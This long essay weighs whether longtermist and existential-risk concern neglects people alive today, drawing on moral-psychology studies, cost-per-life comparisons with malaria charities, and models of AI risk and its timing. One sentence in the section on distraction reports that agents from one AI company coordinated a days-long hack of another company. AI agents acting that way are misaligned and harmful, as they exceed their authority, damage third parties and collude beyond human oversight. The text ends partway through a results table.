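The figures from the study of 1,166 people show how someone could care more than her neighbour about people alive today and still give them less. High scorers averaged 1.80 for the present and 1.52 for future people, while the others averaged 1.57 and 0.73. If a typical participant from each group divided $100 in proportion to those scores, the high scorer would give $54 to the present and $46 to the future, while the other would give $68 to the present and $32 to the future. The scale was not designed for this calculation, so the dollar amounts are only an illustration.

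People also answer differently when a question makes them choose between present and future people. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tested this on two samples and described the results in a discussion of the forum post *older people may place less moral value on the far future*. Between 47% and 61% of respondents thought it more important to put present people first than to treat future people as equals, while 18% to 34% favoured the opposite. Some of the quarter who score highly on the Longtermism Beliefs Scale might therefore no longer do so if its statements mentioned sacrifices in the present, as Syropoulos and colleagues admit.

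Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025), in *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, came closer to a real choice by asking 1,588 Americans to each divide 100 "moral concern points" among family and friends, strangers and people in need, nature, and future generations. Beforehand, some participants did a thought experiment adapted from MacAskill's book. They imagined dropping a glass bottle on a forest path and hearing a child approach, then considered whether it would matter if the child cut herself a century later. They also read a few longtermist principles, such as that future lives have as much value as present ones, and wrote a short reflection.

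Participants who skipped the exercise gave about 66 points to family, friends and acquaintances, and 11 to strangers and people in need. Those who did it gave slightly more to future generations. The extra points came from family and friends, whose share fell to 63, while strangers and people in need still received 11. Law and colleagues then repeated the experiment with about 5,600 people in Argentina, Australia, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Future generations gained about one point, family and friends lost about two, and the researchers again detected no change for strangers and people in need.

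A few minutes of longtermist reasoning did not produce the "theory-induced callousness" that Crary describes. But the participants encountered only a mild form of the theory. They did not read that 10^24 people might live in the future, or multiply anything by that number. Crary is also writing about philosophers who have worked with such ideas for years.

The source of the points also matters. An ordinary person who begins to care about the future can spend less on presents for her cousins, but a charitable foundation's money already goes to strangers, animals or the future. If its trustees want to spend more on the future without raising more money, they have to spend less on strangers or animals. The experiment is therefore better evidence about individuals' moral attitudes than about the choices that worry Torres.

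In an earlier experiment with no limit on concern, Law and colleagues asked some participants to imagine leading a government committee for future generations and write a speech. The researchers found that this exercise even raised regard for outsiders alive today, from 1.79 to 1.93. The result may not hold up, because more people seem to have dropped out of the speech-writing than out of the other tasks, and those who finished a speech about helping others may have been kinder to begin with.

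### Why the far future leaves people cold

If longtermists care at least as much as other people, their reputation for coldness may come partly from how their listeners feel about the future.

Coleman and DeSteno, in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, told 399 participants about a woman named Mary who trips on her daily jog and breaks her ankle. Half read that Mary was living in 2022, and the others that she was living in 2047. Participants then rated their own distress and Mary's pain. Those who read about Mary in 2047 felt less distress (d = 0.23) but did not rate her pain significantly lower. The results were much the same in a second experiment, in which 672 people read that Mary had trouble breathing (d = 0.28 for distress).

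Coleman and DeSteno conclude that people expect the same pain but care less about it. This may be slightly overstated, because the ratings of pain also differed a little, by 0.15 and 0.14. Neither difference is significant alone, but roughly pooling the two gives a result that chance would produce about one time in fifty. However, when Coleman and DeSteno asked a further group only about Mary's pain, they found no difference. The drop in distress was larger than the differences in rated pain, so a lower estimate of her pain is unlikely to explain all of it.

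In a third experiment, 2,448 people decided how much of $20 to give to the Clean Air Task Force, a charity that works against air pollution, and how much to keep. Coleman and DeSteno picked five participants at random and paid out the money as those five had chosen. Some participants read that the charity would help people with lung disease today, and others that it would help people 200 years from now. The first group gave $10.50 on average and the second $9.89. Coleman and DeSteno attribute the 61-cent gap to the second group's weaker empathy. But they measured empathy after the donation, and people who had just kept more money may have understated their concern to match.

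A short imagination exercise can raise empathy for future people. In the last experiment, with 1,179 people, one group spent 30 seconds picturing Mary living 200 years from now, including the expression on her face and the sounds she made. They then reported about as much empathy as people who had read about Mary in the present. Nobody did the exercise for the present-day Mary, though, so it might raise empathy for anyone.

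People also think that future generations matter less, apart from what they feel. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Future-Thinking*, found a bias towards the present in five studies with 1,652 participants. *Future generations hold the lowest moral standing* (2026) reported 15 studies comparing future people with groups that already receive little concern, such as human outsiders, animals and plants. Future people came last, even among participants who cared a great deal about future generations, and whether the researchers treated concern as unlimited or as a limited amount to share out.

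According to Law and Syropoulos (2026), most Americans, whatever their politics, say they care about people living centuries from now. But they rarely mention it in conversation, and Law and Syropoulos suggest that people may therefore underestimate how much others care. This could make advocates for future generations seem more unusual than they are.

### How people judge the helper

Someone who feels little for people in the year 2200 may assume that anyone who argues on their behalf feels little too. Paige Amormino, Brett Mercier and Yoel Inbar showed that people make this kind of inference in everyday cases. The science writer Kara-Yakoubian (2024) describes their four studies in *Anticipated emotions shape moral praise and character judgments of helpers*. Participants read about good deeds, such as finding lost kittens or helping an elderly woman across the street. They said how much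 distress and concern they would feel in the helper's place, then rated the helper's character.

Helpers in more emotional situations received more praise, even after the researchers controlled for how much good each deed seemed to do. Participants apparently used their own feelings to guess the helper's feelings, and then used those to guess his or her motive. In the fourth study, the researchers told some participants that the helper had a brain condition that left him unemotional and reliant on rational calculation. Those participants thought his motives were less moral and gave him less credit for the same deed.

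Effective altruists often describe their choices as calculations, which may make them seem unfeeling. When an advocate says that a donation cuts the chance of extinction by one in 300 billion, her listeners have no particular person to feel sorry for, and they may conclude that she feels no sympathy either.

People also think less of helpers who neglect those closer to them. Law, Campbell and Gaesser (2021), in *Biased benevolence*, studied cases in which someone does more good by helping distant strangers but has nothing left for people who are socially closer. Participants found this less morally acceptable than helping the closer people at the strangers' expense. They also thought worse of their relationship with such a helper and became less willing to cooperate with her. These reactions persisted when the strangers lived no further away, so participants were responding to social distance.

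But this should count against malaria donors too. A nurse in Leeds who sends money to Malawi is helping people her friends will never meet. If she looks colder when she switches to the far future, it may be because her friends place future people even further out than poor strangers, as the 15 studies would predict. No one seems to have tested this with longtermists. Syropoulos and colleagues named it as a question for future research in 2024, and there appears to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 of how the public sees people who work on existential risk. Law and colleagues do list concern for one's moral reputation among the barriers to caring about future generations.

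### When the victims are alive today

Much of this research doesn't apply well to people who fear a catastrophe within ten years. The nearest date on the Longtermism Beliefs Scale is 1,000 years away. Nanda, who was thinking of dangers within his own lifetime, might well score below 75 and end up in the comparison group. The finding that high scorers care more about the present is therefore not evidence for or against the charge in his case. To learn about people like Nanda, psychologists would have to recruit them and give them the same tests.

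The low standing of future generations is less of an obstacle in his case. Most of the people a pandemic would kill in 2035 are already alive. They would include the listener's family and friends, to whom participants in the American experiment gave about two thirds of their points. Law, Campbell and Gaesser's penalty ought to shrink too, because a donor who pays for pandemic prevention protects her neighbours along with everyone else.

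The drop in empathy may be harder to avoid. In 2022, participants read about Mary, a jogger injured in 2047, and felt less distress for her than for a woman with the same injury in the present. The story did not place Mary in a later generation, and anyone over 25 in 2047 had already been born when participants read it. Coleman and DeSteno did not test a gap of ten years, and the drop might be smaller or disappear over that period. But if it depends on when the suffering happens rather than on who suffers, it will also apply to future suffering among people alive now.

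Alexander's phrase "you and everyone you know" could help because it gives listeners particular faces to picture, much as the 30-second exercise did. But that exercise was about one woman who was short of breath, so it doesn't show whether people can picture the deaths of billions in the same way.

A catastrophe in ten years is also uncertain in a way that malaria is not. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) describe the general problem as a choice between a life you know you can save today and the possibility of saving ten tomorrow. In the Mary experiments, participants read about an injury that definitely occurs, so their answers can't show how people feel about one that probably won't. Coleman and DeSteno note that people would generally rather work on known problems than on risks that may never materialise. Someone can have this preference without being biased against the future, and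 may be right to have it if the risk is small.

That leaves the impression that calculating is cold, which probably arises as much with near disasters as with distant ones. When the nurse explains that she has moved her donations to pandemic prevention, she is likely to talk about probabilities, because no one has fallen ill yet. Her friend remembers her talking about children with malaria, and he may take the change in how she talks for a change in how she feels. Nothing in these studies suggests that he would be right.

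## Counting the benefit to people alive today

The nurse's friend might accept that she still cares about sick children, but ask whether a dollar spent on preventing pandemics does as much for people alive today as a dollar spent on malaria. The nurse could rightly answer that a bad enough pandemic would kill poor children along with everybody else. But that doesn't settle the question, because a donation that helps people can still help them much less than another would have.

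Comparing the two takes a short calculation:

expected lives saved = people now alive × reduction in the risk

cost per life saved = money spent ÷ expected lives saved

Suppose a project lowers the chance that everyone dies from 3% to 2%. With eight billion people alive, that reduction of one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. The project will probably make no difference, but there is a small chance that it saves everybody. Whether a small chance of being saved gives people the same claim on a donor as children who are already ill is a separate moral question.

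In *“Long-termism” vs. “existential risk”*, Alexander considered a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse. With about seven billion people alive, that chance is worth 7,000 lives, and he estimated that the charities GiveWell recommends would need about $30 million to save as many. Buying the chance for less than $30 million would therefore do more good per dollar than malaria prevention, even if future generations count for nothing. Alexander thought $30 million could probably buy a much larger reduction in risk.

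In his second case, a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. Alexander assumed that poverty is 10% as bad as death, so each option is worth as much as preventing 100 million deaths. Someone who counts only these people would have no reason to prefer either option, while a longtermist would try to prevent the war because of all the people who would otherwise never be born.

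Alexander admitted that he chose the certain rescue of a billion people to make the two options equal, and that such an offer almost never exists. But the options stay equal if both are scaled down by the same factor. A donor who could either lift 10,000 people out of poverty or lower the chance of the same war by one in ten million would do as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths either way. Donors do face choices of roughly that size. They can find out fairly well what the poverty programme achieves, but have little hope of learning whether the other project lowers the chance of war by one in ten million or one in a billion.

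### What a billion dollars would have to achieve

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) lists the average cost per life saved for grants GiveWell directed in 2022–2024: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives for childhood vaccination and $5,500 for mosquito nets. As a rough check, GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* shows that it directed $427 million in the year to January 2026 to programmes it expects to save about 86,000 lives, which works out at just under $5,000 each. That slightly overstates the cost, because the $427 million includes grants with other aims, such as raising incomes, and GiveWell counted lives only for grants meant mainly to prevent deaths.

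At $5,000 a life, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. To match that, a project against extinction has to reduce the risk by 200,000 divided by eight billion, which is 0.0025 percentage points, or one chance in 40,000. At GiveWell's lowest cost the project would need 0.0036 points, and at its highest 0.0023, so the choice of charity matters little. The size of the reduction matters enormously:

| Reduction in risk bought with $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life saved |
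|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8,000,000 | $125 |
| 0.01 | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.0025 (break-even) | 200,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.00025 | 20,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.000025 | 2,000 | $500,000 |

If the true reduction is ten times smaller than a donor believes, each life costs ten times as much to save. A donor who expects a reduction of 0.01 points thinks her money will save four times as many lives as it would at the malaria charity. If she has overestimated the reduction by a factor of ten, it will save only 40 percent as many. Researchers have tested malaria medicine by comparing children who got it with children who did not, but they cannot compare the world with the pandemic project to the same world without it.

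Counting years of life instead of lives favours the malaria charity, by less than two to one. Malaria mostly kills children under five, who would otherwise have had most of their lives ahead of them, whereas the average person alive today has perhaps 40 years left. But a project that makes extinction less likely usually makes smaller disasters less likely too. If the billion dollars also cut the chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people by 0.1 percentage points, it would save another 100,000 expected lives, half of what the project needs to break even.

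### Expected deaths and the next dollar

People often compare causes by expected deaths, which don't show how much good the next donation would do. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. A 1% chance that everyone dies this century comes to 80 million expected deaths, or 800,000 a year. Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk gives over 13 million a year, if we pretend that every existential catastrophe kills everybody. Advocates can easily conclude from these totals that existential risk deserves the next donation.

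The best use of a donation depends on how many deaths the next dollar prevents, not on how many the whole problem causes, because a donor can't pay to solve the whole problem. A town might lose twenty people a year to heart disease and one to an unguarded level crossing, and the best use of the council's next $2,000 could still be a barrier at the crossing. By the same reasoning, critics who defend malaria charities need to show that a net costs about $6 and works, not just that 600,000 people really do die of the disease.

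A 1% chance of extinction from AI within Nanda's lifetime would make it one of the worst dangers people face, but his argument doesn't show how much an extra researcher could lower that chance. Lifland (2022) made this objection in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* and noted that Nanda had not compared the result with other ways of helping.

Each additional dollar also tends to reduce risk by less than the one before. In an invented example from Shulman and Thornley, there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then ends in existential catastrophe, for a combined risk of 1%. Safer research halves the first chance, which cuts the combined risk by half a percentage point. A monitoring system that halves the second chance would cut the risk by the same amount on its own, but by only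 a quarter of a percentage point once the research is safer. If the system costs the same either way, each expected life it saves then costs twice as much.

So the case based on people alive today looks strongest where a danger is large and few people are working on it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, took this position in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He thought the risks from advanced AI were so big and so neglected that they would deserve attention even on modest estimates of how many people they affect. He was less convinced that anyone should work on very small risks of extinction.

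### Two attempts at the sum for donors

Gregory Lewis, a doctor and biosecurity researcher, estimated in 2018 the value of preventing extinction on a person-affecting view. He calculated that extinction would take 247 billion years of life from 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly at one in 10,000 each year. He then supposed that spending $1 billion a year would reduce the risk over the century from 1% to 0.99%.

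Multiplying the central figures gives about 250,000 years of life for each billion dollars, or $4,000 per year of life. Lewis used ranges instead of single numbers and got an average of $9,200, with results ranging from $1,500 to $26,000. Rich countries often pay more than that for each year of life gained through medical treatment. But a malaria charity that saves a small child for $5,000 probably buys a year of life for less than $100. Lewis concluded that preventing extinction was good value for someone with a person-affecting view, though unlikely to be the best value, and he thought we should be suspicious if it had turned out to be the best.

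On Lewis's central figures, saving a life costs about $130,000. One reader of his estimate had done a similar calculation for AI and got $125. Both assumed that the money would remove a hundredth of the risk. But the reader put the risk at 10% over 50 years, ten times Lewis's figure, and assumed that a single payment of $1 billion would be enough, while Lewis assumed that the world would pay $1 billion every year for a century. These two differences account for nearly all of the thousandfold gap. Neither man had evidence that would rule out the other's numbers, though Lewis said his were on the cautious side.

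Lewis also pointed out that timing matters. If only people alive today count, a catastrophe in 2030 would be a much greater loss than one in 2090, because most of today's adults will have died of something else by then. The difference shrinks if people who will be born anyway also count. Either way, someone who cares mainly about the living has more reason to worry about a danger likely to come soon.

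Lifland set out to test the claim that existential risk would be a priority even if future people counted for nothing. He called his figures rough:

| Cause | What Lifland assumed | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $100 million a year for 30 years removes a hundredth of a 10% risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | About ten times as effective as global health, after converting animals' suffering into human lives | $450 |
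| Engineered pandemics | A published estimate of about $104,000, cut to the optimistic end of what he thought plausible | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $25 billion removes a hundredth of a 40% risk of a war that kills five billion | $1,250 |
| Global health | GiveWell's estimate at the time | $4,500 |

Preventing any of the three catastrophes comes out ahead of malaria nets, which seems to support Alexander. But Lifland thought many of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, so he considered existential risk and the rival causes roughly level. To put existential risk clearly first, someone would need to care about future people or defend disputed claims about how easily money reduces the risks and how much animals matter.

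The row on pandemics shows how weakly supported the ranking is. Lifland began with a calculation in which spending $250 billion lowered a risk from 3% to 2.97%, at a cost of $104,000 per life saved. The calculation had been presented as conservative, and he divided its result by about a hundred, to $1,000. At the first figure, pandemic prevention would be about twenty times less cost-effective than GiveWell's charities, and at the second it is more than four times as cost-effective. He had reasons for choosing the lower figure, such as the benefit of stopping smaller pandemics, but they don't establish that the factor should be a hundred.

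In the comments below Lifland's post, Alexander replied that ordinary people don't choose causes by this kind of calculation. He said that among causes that help the living now, only animal welfare comes close to existential risk in the table, and that nobody choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages would work out the cost per life first. He added that effective altruists didn't fully follow such calculations either, since they spent more on global health than on AI and animal welfare combined. He thought a perfect philosopher would have a dozen other awkward questions to settle, such as whether human extinction would be good for farm animals.

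This is a sensible account of how people respond to danger, but it doesn't help the nurse. She was choosing between pandemics and malaria, and her friend was thinking of the child, not chickens. Alexander then said that his own longtermism, such as it was, depended on thinking that "the human race going extinct would be extra bad", even compared with many billions of deaths. That is a reason to put extinction first, but it relies on more than the danger to "you and everyone you know".

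### Why the case is easier to make to governments

Shulman and Thornley claim that preventing catastrophe passes the ordinary test the United States uses to decide whether a safety measure is worth the money, not that it beats the best charity in the world. They show each step of their calculation.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They combine Ord's figures of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war into a risk of at least 17% over a hundred years, or about 1.85% over the next ten. Fewer than nine billion people will be alive in that decade, so if a catastrophe happens, each person has at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in it. An American therefore has about a 1% chance of being killed this way within the decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

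They then list measures such as better protective equipment, vaccine research, wastewater monitoring for new germs, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

1. With 330 million Americans, that reduction saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
2. The Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
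3. They suppose that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits at the end, and discount the benefits at 7% a year for ten years. That leaves $646 billion.
4. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so even their share, about $517 billion, exceeds the cost.

They chose most of these inputs to be unfavourable to their conclusion. With a reduction of 0.5 points, which they think more realistic, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost. The weakest input is the reduction. They defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand possible versions of our world and consider whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but it is still a judgement. On their cautious figures the benefits are only about 1.6 times the cost,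 and governments often spend more than they planned and get less for it.

Part of the case doesn't depend on guesses about unprecedented disasters. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic of that kind occurs about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the proposed pandemic measures would cost.

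The same programme looks much less cost-effective than a malaria charity. Lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save at least five million lives worldwide on average, so $400 billion comes to up to $80,000 per life. If the reduction were 0.5 points, the cost would be up to $16,000 per life, about three times GiveWell's figure. Some parts of the programme are probably far more cost-effective than the average. Shulman and Thornley allow $10 billion for AI safety and governance, which would match GiveWell's figure if that spending alone lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.04 points. But the programme as a whole passes the government's test mainly because American agencies will spend over a thousand times as much to save an American as GiveWell spends to save a child in Burkina Faso.

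Economists who study AI have reached even larger sums. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the usual American value of about $10 million per life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual national income per person. In most of the cases he modelled, the United States could justify spending at least 1% of its income every year on reducing AI risk, even giving no weight to future generations. Stanford GSB (2026) puts that at more than $310 billion a year. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its income during Covid to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

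*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that a planner acting for everybody would pay at least 10% of all consumption each year, even on the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The calculation assumes that this payment removes the danger completely. It estimates what safety would be worth but doesn't show that another billion dollars of research would achieve it. Jones says the right amount to spend depends on how well the spending works.

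A government that cared only about its present citizens would spend far more on preventing catastrophes, so these arguments answer the charge that such spending shows a lack of concern for people alive now. But the nurse's friend wasn't suggesting that she spend her money on highway barriers instead, so the arguments don't address that objection.

### How far the risk estimates disagree

Each of these calculations is no more reliable than its estimate of the danger, and informed people disagree widely about the danger. Shulman and Thornley report that a 2025 forecast on Metaculus, a site where people make and score predictions, gave an 11% chance of thermonuclear war before 2070. Ord's estimate is 5% for a full-scale war over a whole century. From two other Metaculus forecasts, Shulman and Thornley calculate a 7.6% chance that, before 2100, an engineered germ will kill at least a tenth of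 humanity within five years. One of the estimates they cite for the yearly chance of a nuclear war growing out of a crisis ranges from 0.02% to 0.5%, so the upper figure is 25 times the lower.

Estimates of the risk vary most for AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* treats LeCun's view as a probability of about 1%, the bottom of the range among experts. The median answer in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers was a 5% chance of extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control. At the other end, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would almost certainly kill everyone. The highest and lowest estimates therefore differ by a factor of nearly a hundred. Shulman and Thornley also note, as a reason for doubt, that researchers in an earlier survey gave very different answers when the question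 changed only slightly.

Suppose $1 billion removes a thousandth of the risk from AI, however large that risk is. If the risk is 1%, saving a life costs $12,500, and malaria nets are the better buy. At 5%, the cost falls to $2,500, and AI safety is the better buy. At 95%, it is about $130. But a high estimate of the risk is not always a good argument for donating, because the share that money can remove probably changes with the risk. People who think disaster is almost certain usually consider the technical problem extremely hard, and they may expect very little from another billion dollars of research. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide ban instead.

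### Where the two outlooks recommend different things

Alexander is largely right, for now, that concern for the living and concern for the far future rarely lead to different choices. Shulman and Thornley argue that an ordinary cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one, because both would justify the most effective measures against AI disasters and pandemics, and further measures add less and less. Even so, the two concerns do lead to different choices in several cases, and in some of them people who use the existential-risk framing give the wrong reason for what they want to do.

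Someone who counts only people alive today will pay about 1% more to prevent a plague that kills everybody than to prevent one that kills 99% of humanity. A longtermist may pay many times more, for the sake of the generations that could follow.

Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, trace this long-run argument to the philosopher Derek Parfit. According to a forum summary of their chapter, *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, they compare disasters by dividing the share of long-run value each one destroys by the share of short-run value it destroys. For extinction the ratio is exactly one, because all value is lost in both the short and the long run. For a plague that kills half of humanity, the ratio is below one if the population later recovers. If the losses were permanent, a smaller disaster could have a ratio close to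 that of extinction, even on a longtermist's count. Alexandrie and Eden conclude that preventing extinction is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models.

In a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, which Shulman and Thornley cite, only 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. A speaker who leaves out future generations therefore omits a consideration that persuades many people that extinction is uniquely bad.

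Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%, but the chance that one causes an existential catastrophe this century at only 0.1%. For people alive today, a war that kills five billion is one of the worst things that could happen, whether or not the survivors recover. A donor who cares about people alive today should therefore give high priority to reducing nuclear risk. A strong longtermist with the same budget would probably move some of the money to AI and pandemics, though a nuclear war could also leave humanity more vulnerable to later threats.

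The two outlooks differ even more over refuges, which are well-stocked shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. Shulman and Thornley suggest that Americans might pay $5 a head each year for them, or $1.65 billion in total. Suppose the shelters hold 10,000 people and there is a 1% chance that anyone needs them in the next ten years. Over the decade they would save 100 lives on average for $16.5 billion, or $165 million each. No one who cared only about people alive today would build them at that price, except perhaps to secure a place inside. A longtermist could consider them a bargain, because those 10,000 people might be the ancestors of everyone who lives afterwards.

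Shulman and Thornley propose that longtermists argue for this choice in public rather than have governments impose it. Governments would then pay for refuges to the extent that citizens are willing.

Counting only the benefit to people alive today also gives less weight to safety that lasts. Imagine two projects that cost the same. One lowers the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points over the next twenty years and then stops working. The other lowers it by 0.001 points in every twenty-year period for a thousand years. The first is clearly better for people alive today, since it lowers their risk by three times as much in the years when most of them are still alive, but a longtermist would readily choose the second.

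The formula also counts only deaths, so it leaves out a permanent world dictatorship that kills no one. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill gave a related example in which AI does what its makers want, but they use it to lock in bad values permanently. The warning that "you and everyone you know" may die doesn't cover this outcome, though he thought it could eliminate a large share of the future's potential value.

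### Gambling on AI for the sake of the living

MacAskill also worried about arguing only from the interests of people now alive. Some of them might hear how powerful AI could become, decide that the benefits to themselves were worth the danger, and want it built faster.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, has since worked out an argument of this kind. He counts only existing people, who in his simplest model have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence found treatments that kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everybody at once. Launching then raises average life expectancy if

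(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. With a much more modest gain, from 40 years to 60, the limit is still 33%.

Bostrom doesn't say that anyone should accept a 97% risk. In his later models, developers can make AI safer by waiting, but people keep dying of ordinary causes while they wait. The best delay in most of these models is a few years at most, though it is longer if the initial danger is high and safety improves slowly, or if people care less about distant years. In the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stressed that he had left out other important considerations, including how to minimise existential risk. He had shown earlier that, from an impersonal point of view, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made the future safer.

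Other models lead to similar conclusions, though their results depend heavily on what people want. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for very fast economic growth. With a common formula for how much people value extra income, the answer was 33%. If people care less about getting richer once they are comfortable, it falls to 2% or below. But if AI could also halve death rates, even these cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%. As Jones puts it, "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that people who care only about their own survival should accept bigger risks than would be reasonable for humanity as a whole.

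The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. One can argue against that case without appealing to people in the far future. An average doesn't show who bears the loss, and an eight-year-old girl has far more to lose from an early launch than her 90-year-old great-grandmother. Besides a long life for themselves, most people want their children to outlive them, and many would hate to think that nobody would be left.

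But those replies rely on more than the number of lives at stake, and the great-grandmother can fairly object that she is one of the people alive today. If she has two years left and AI might cure her, she may not want to wait, even when warned that it could also kill her.

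## Checking whether present suffering loses attention or money

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of extinction takes concern, money or political effort away from present harms. For example, colleagues who hear a nurse talk about pandemics may think less about malaria, give less to fight it, or stop caring whether politicians act on it, even if her own feelings and calculations are sound. The hypothesis could easily be true of donations but not of newspaper readers' concern, so the effects on concern, money and political effort each need their own evidence.

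Most of the argument has been about AI. In June 2023, shortly after hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction, *Nature* published an editorial telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors concluded by dismissing "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and asking for serious discussion of actual risks, in a passage quoted by the philosopher Huw Price in *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

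Alex Hanna, who studies the labour behind AI systems, and the linguist Emily Bender made a longer case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (titled "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction" in print). They wrote about wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. They argued that AI companies publish bad research about imaginary dangers, which misdirects the regulators who believe it. Bender repeated the charge in May 2026, when she told the BBC that companies were saying "look over here" while their products damaged the environment and exploited workers (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

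A man arrested because face recognition software misidentified him is suffering now, so he belongs in this argument as much as a child with malaria does. But evidence about one may not apply to the other. Someone who reads about rogue AI might become more suspicious of face recognition and forget about malaria.

Hanna and Bender also believe that all-powerful machines "going rogue" are a fantasy. If they are right, any attention to such machines is wasted, even if it takes none away from wrongful arrests. But "fantasy" became harder to defend in 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face that lasted several days (Coefficient Giving, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). The hack was far less serious than human extinction, but it did involve AI systems doing serious harm together.

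Price replied to *Nature* with a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one in 100,000, while engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. For a technology that might kill eight billion people, Price suggests a crude upper limit of about one in ten million, the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight. He concludes that people who want to set aside the danger from AI need to be extremely sure they are right, and that *Nature*'s editors could not have been that sure.

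This is a good argument for giving some attention to extinction, but it doesn't show that doing so takes no attention or money from people suffering now. Price borrows the example of an emergency room, where doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. They are right to do so, but a patient with a broken wrist waits longer as a result. Price asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks. He grants that time and money are limited, and thinks this is a reason for the two groups of researchers to work together. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, add that dealing with AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. When the same rule serves both purposes, neither problem has to wait for the other. Researchers can test whether people care less about present suffering after hearing about extinction.

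### Five headlines about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that any difference between the groups would come from the subject rather than the writing.

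Participants then rated statements about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks (such as bias, misinformation and job losses) and its benefits. In the first study, they said how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, since a person can think an event unlikely but terrible, so the second study asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study included all three questions.

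The effects of the existential headlines are listed below. The adjusted P value accounts for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as good evidence that an effect is not just chance.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
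| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

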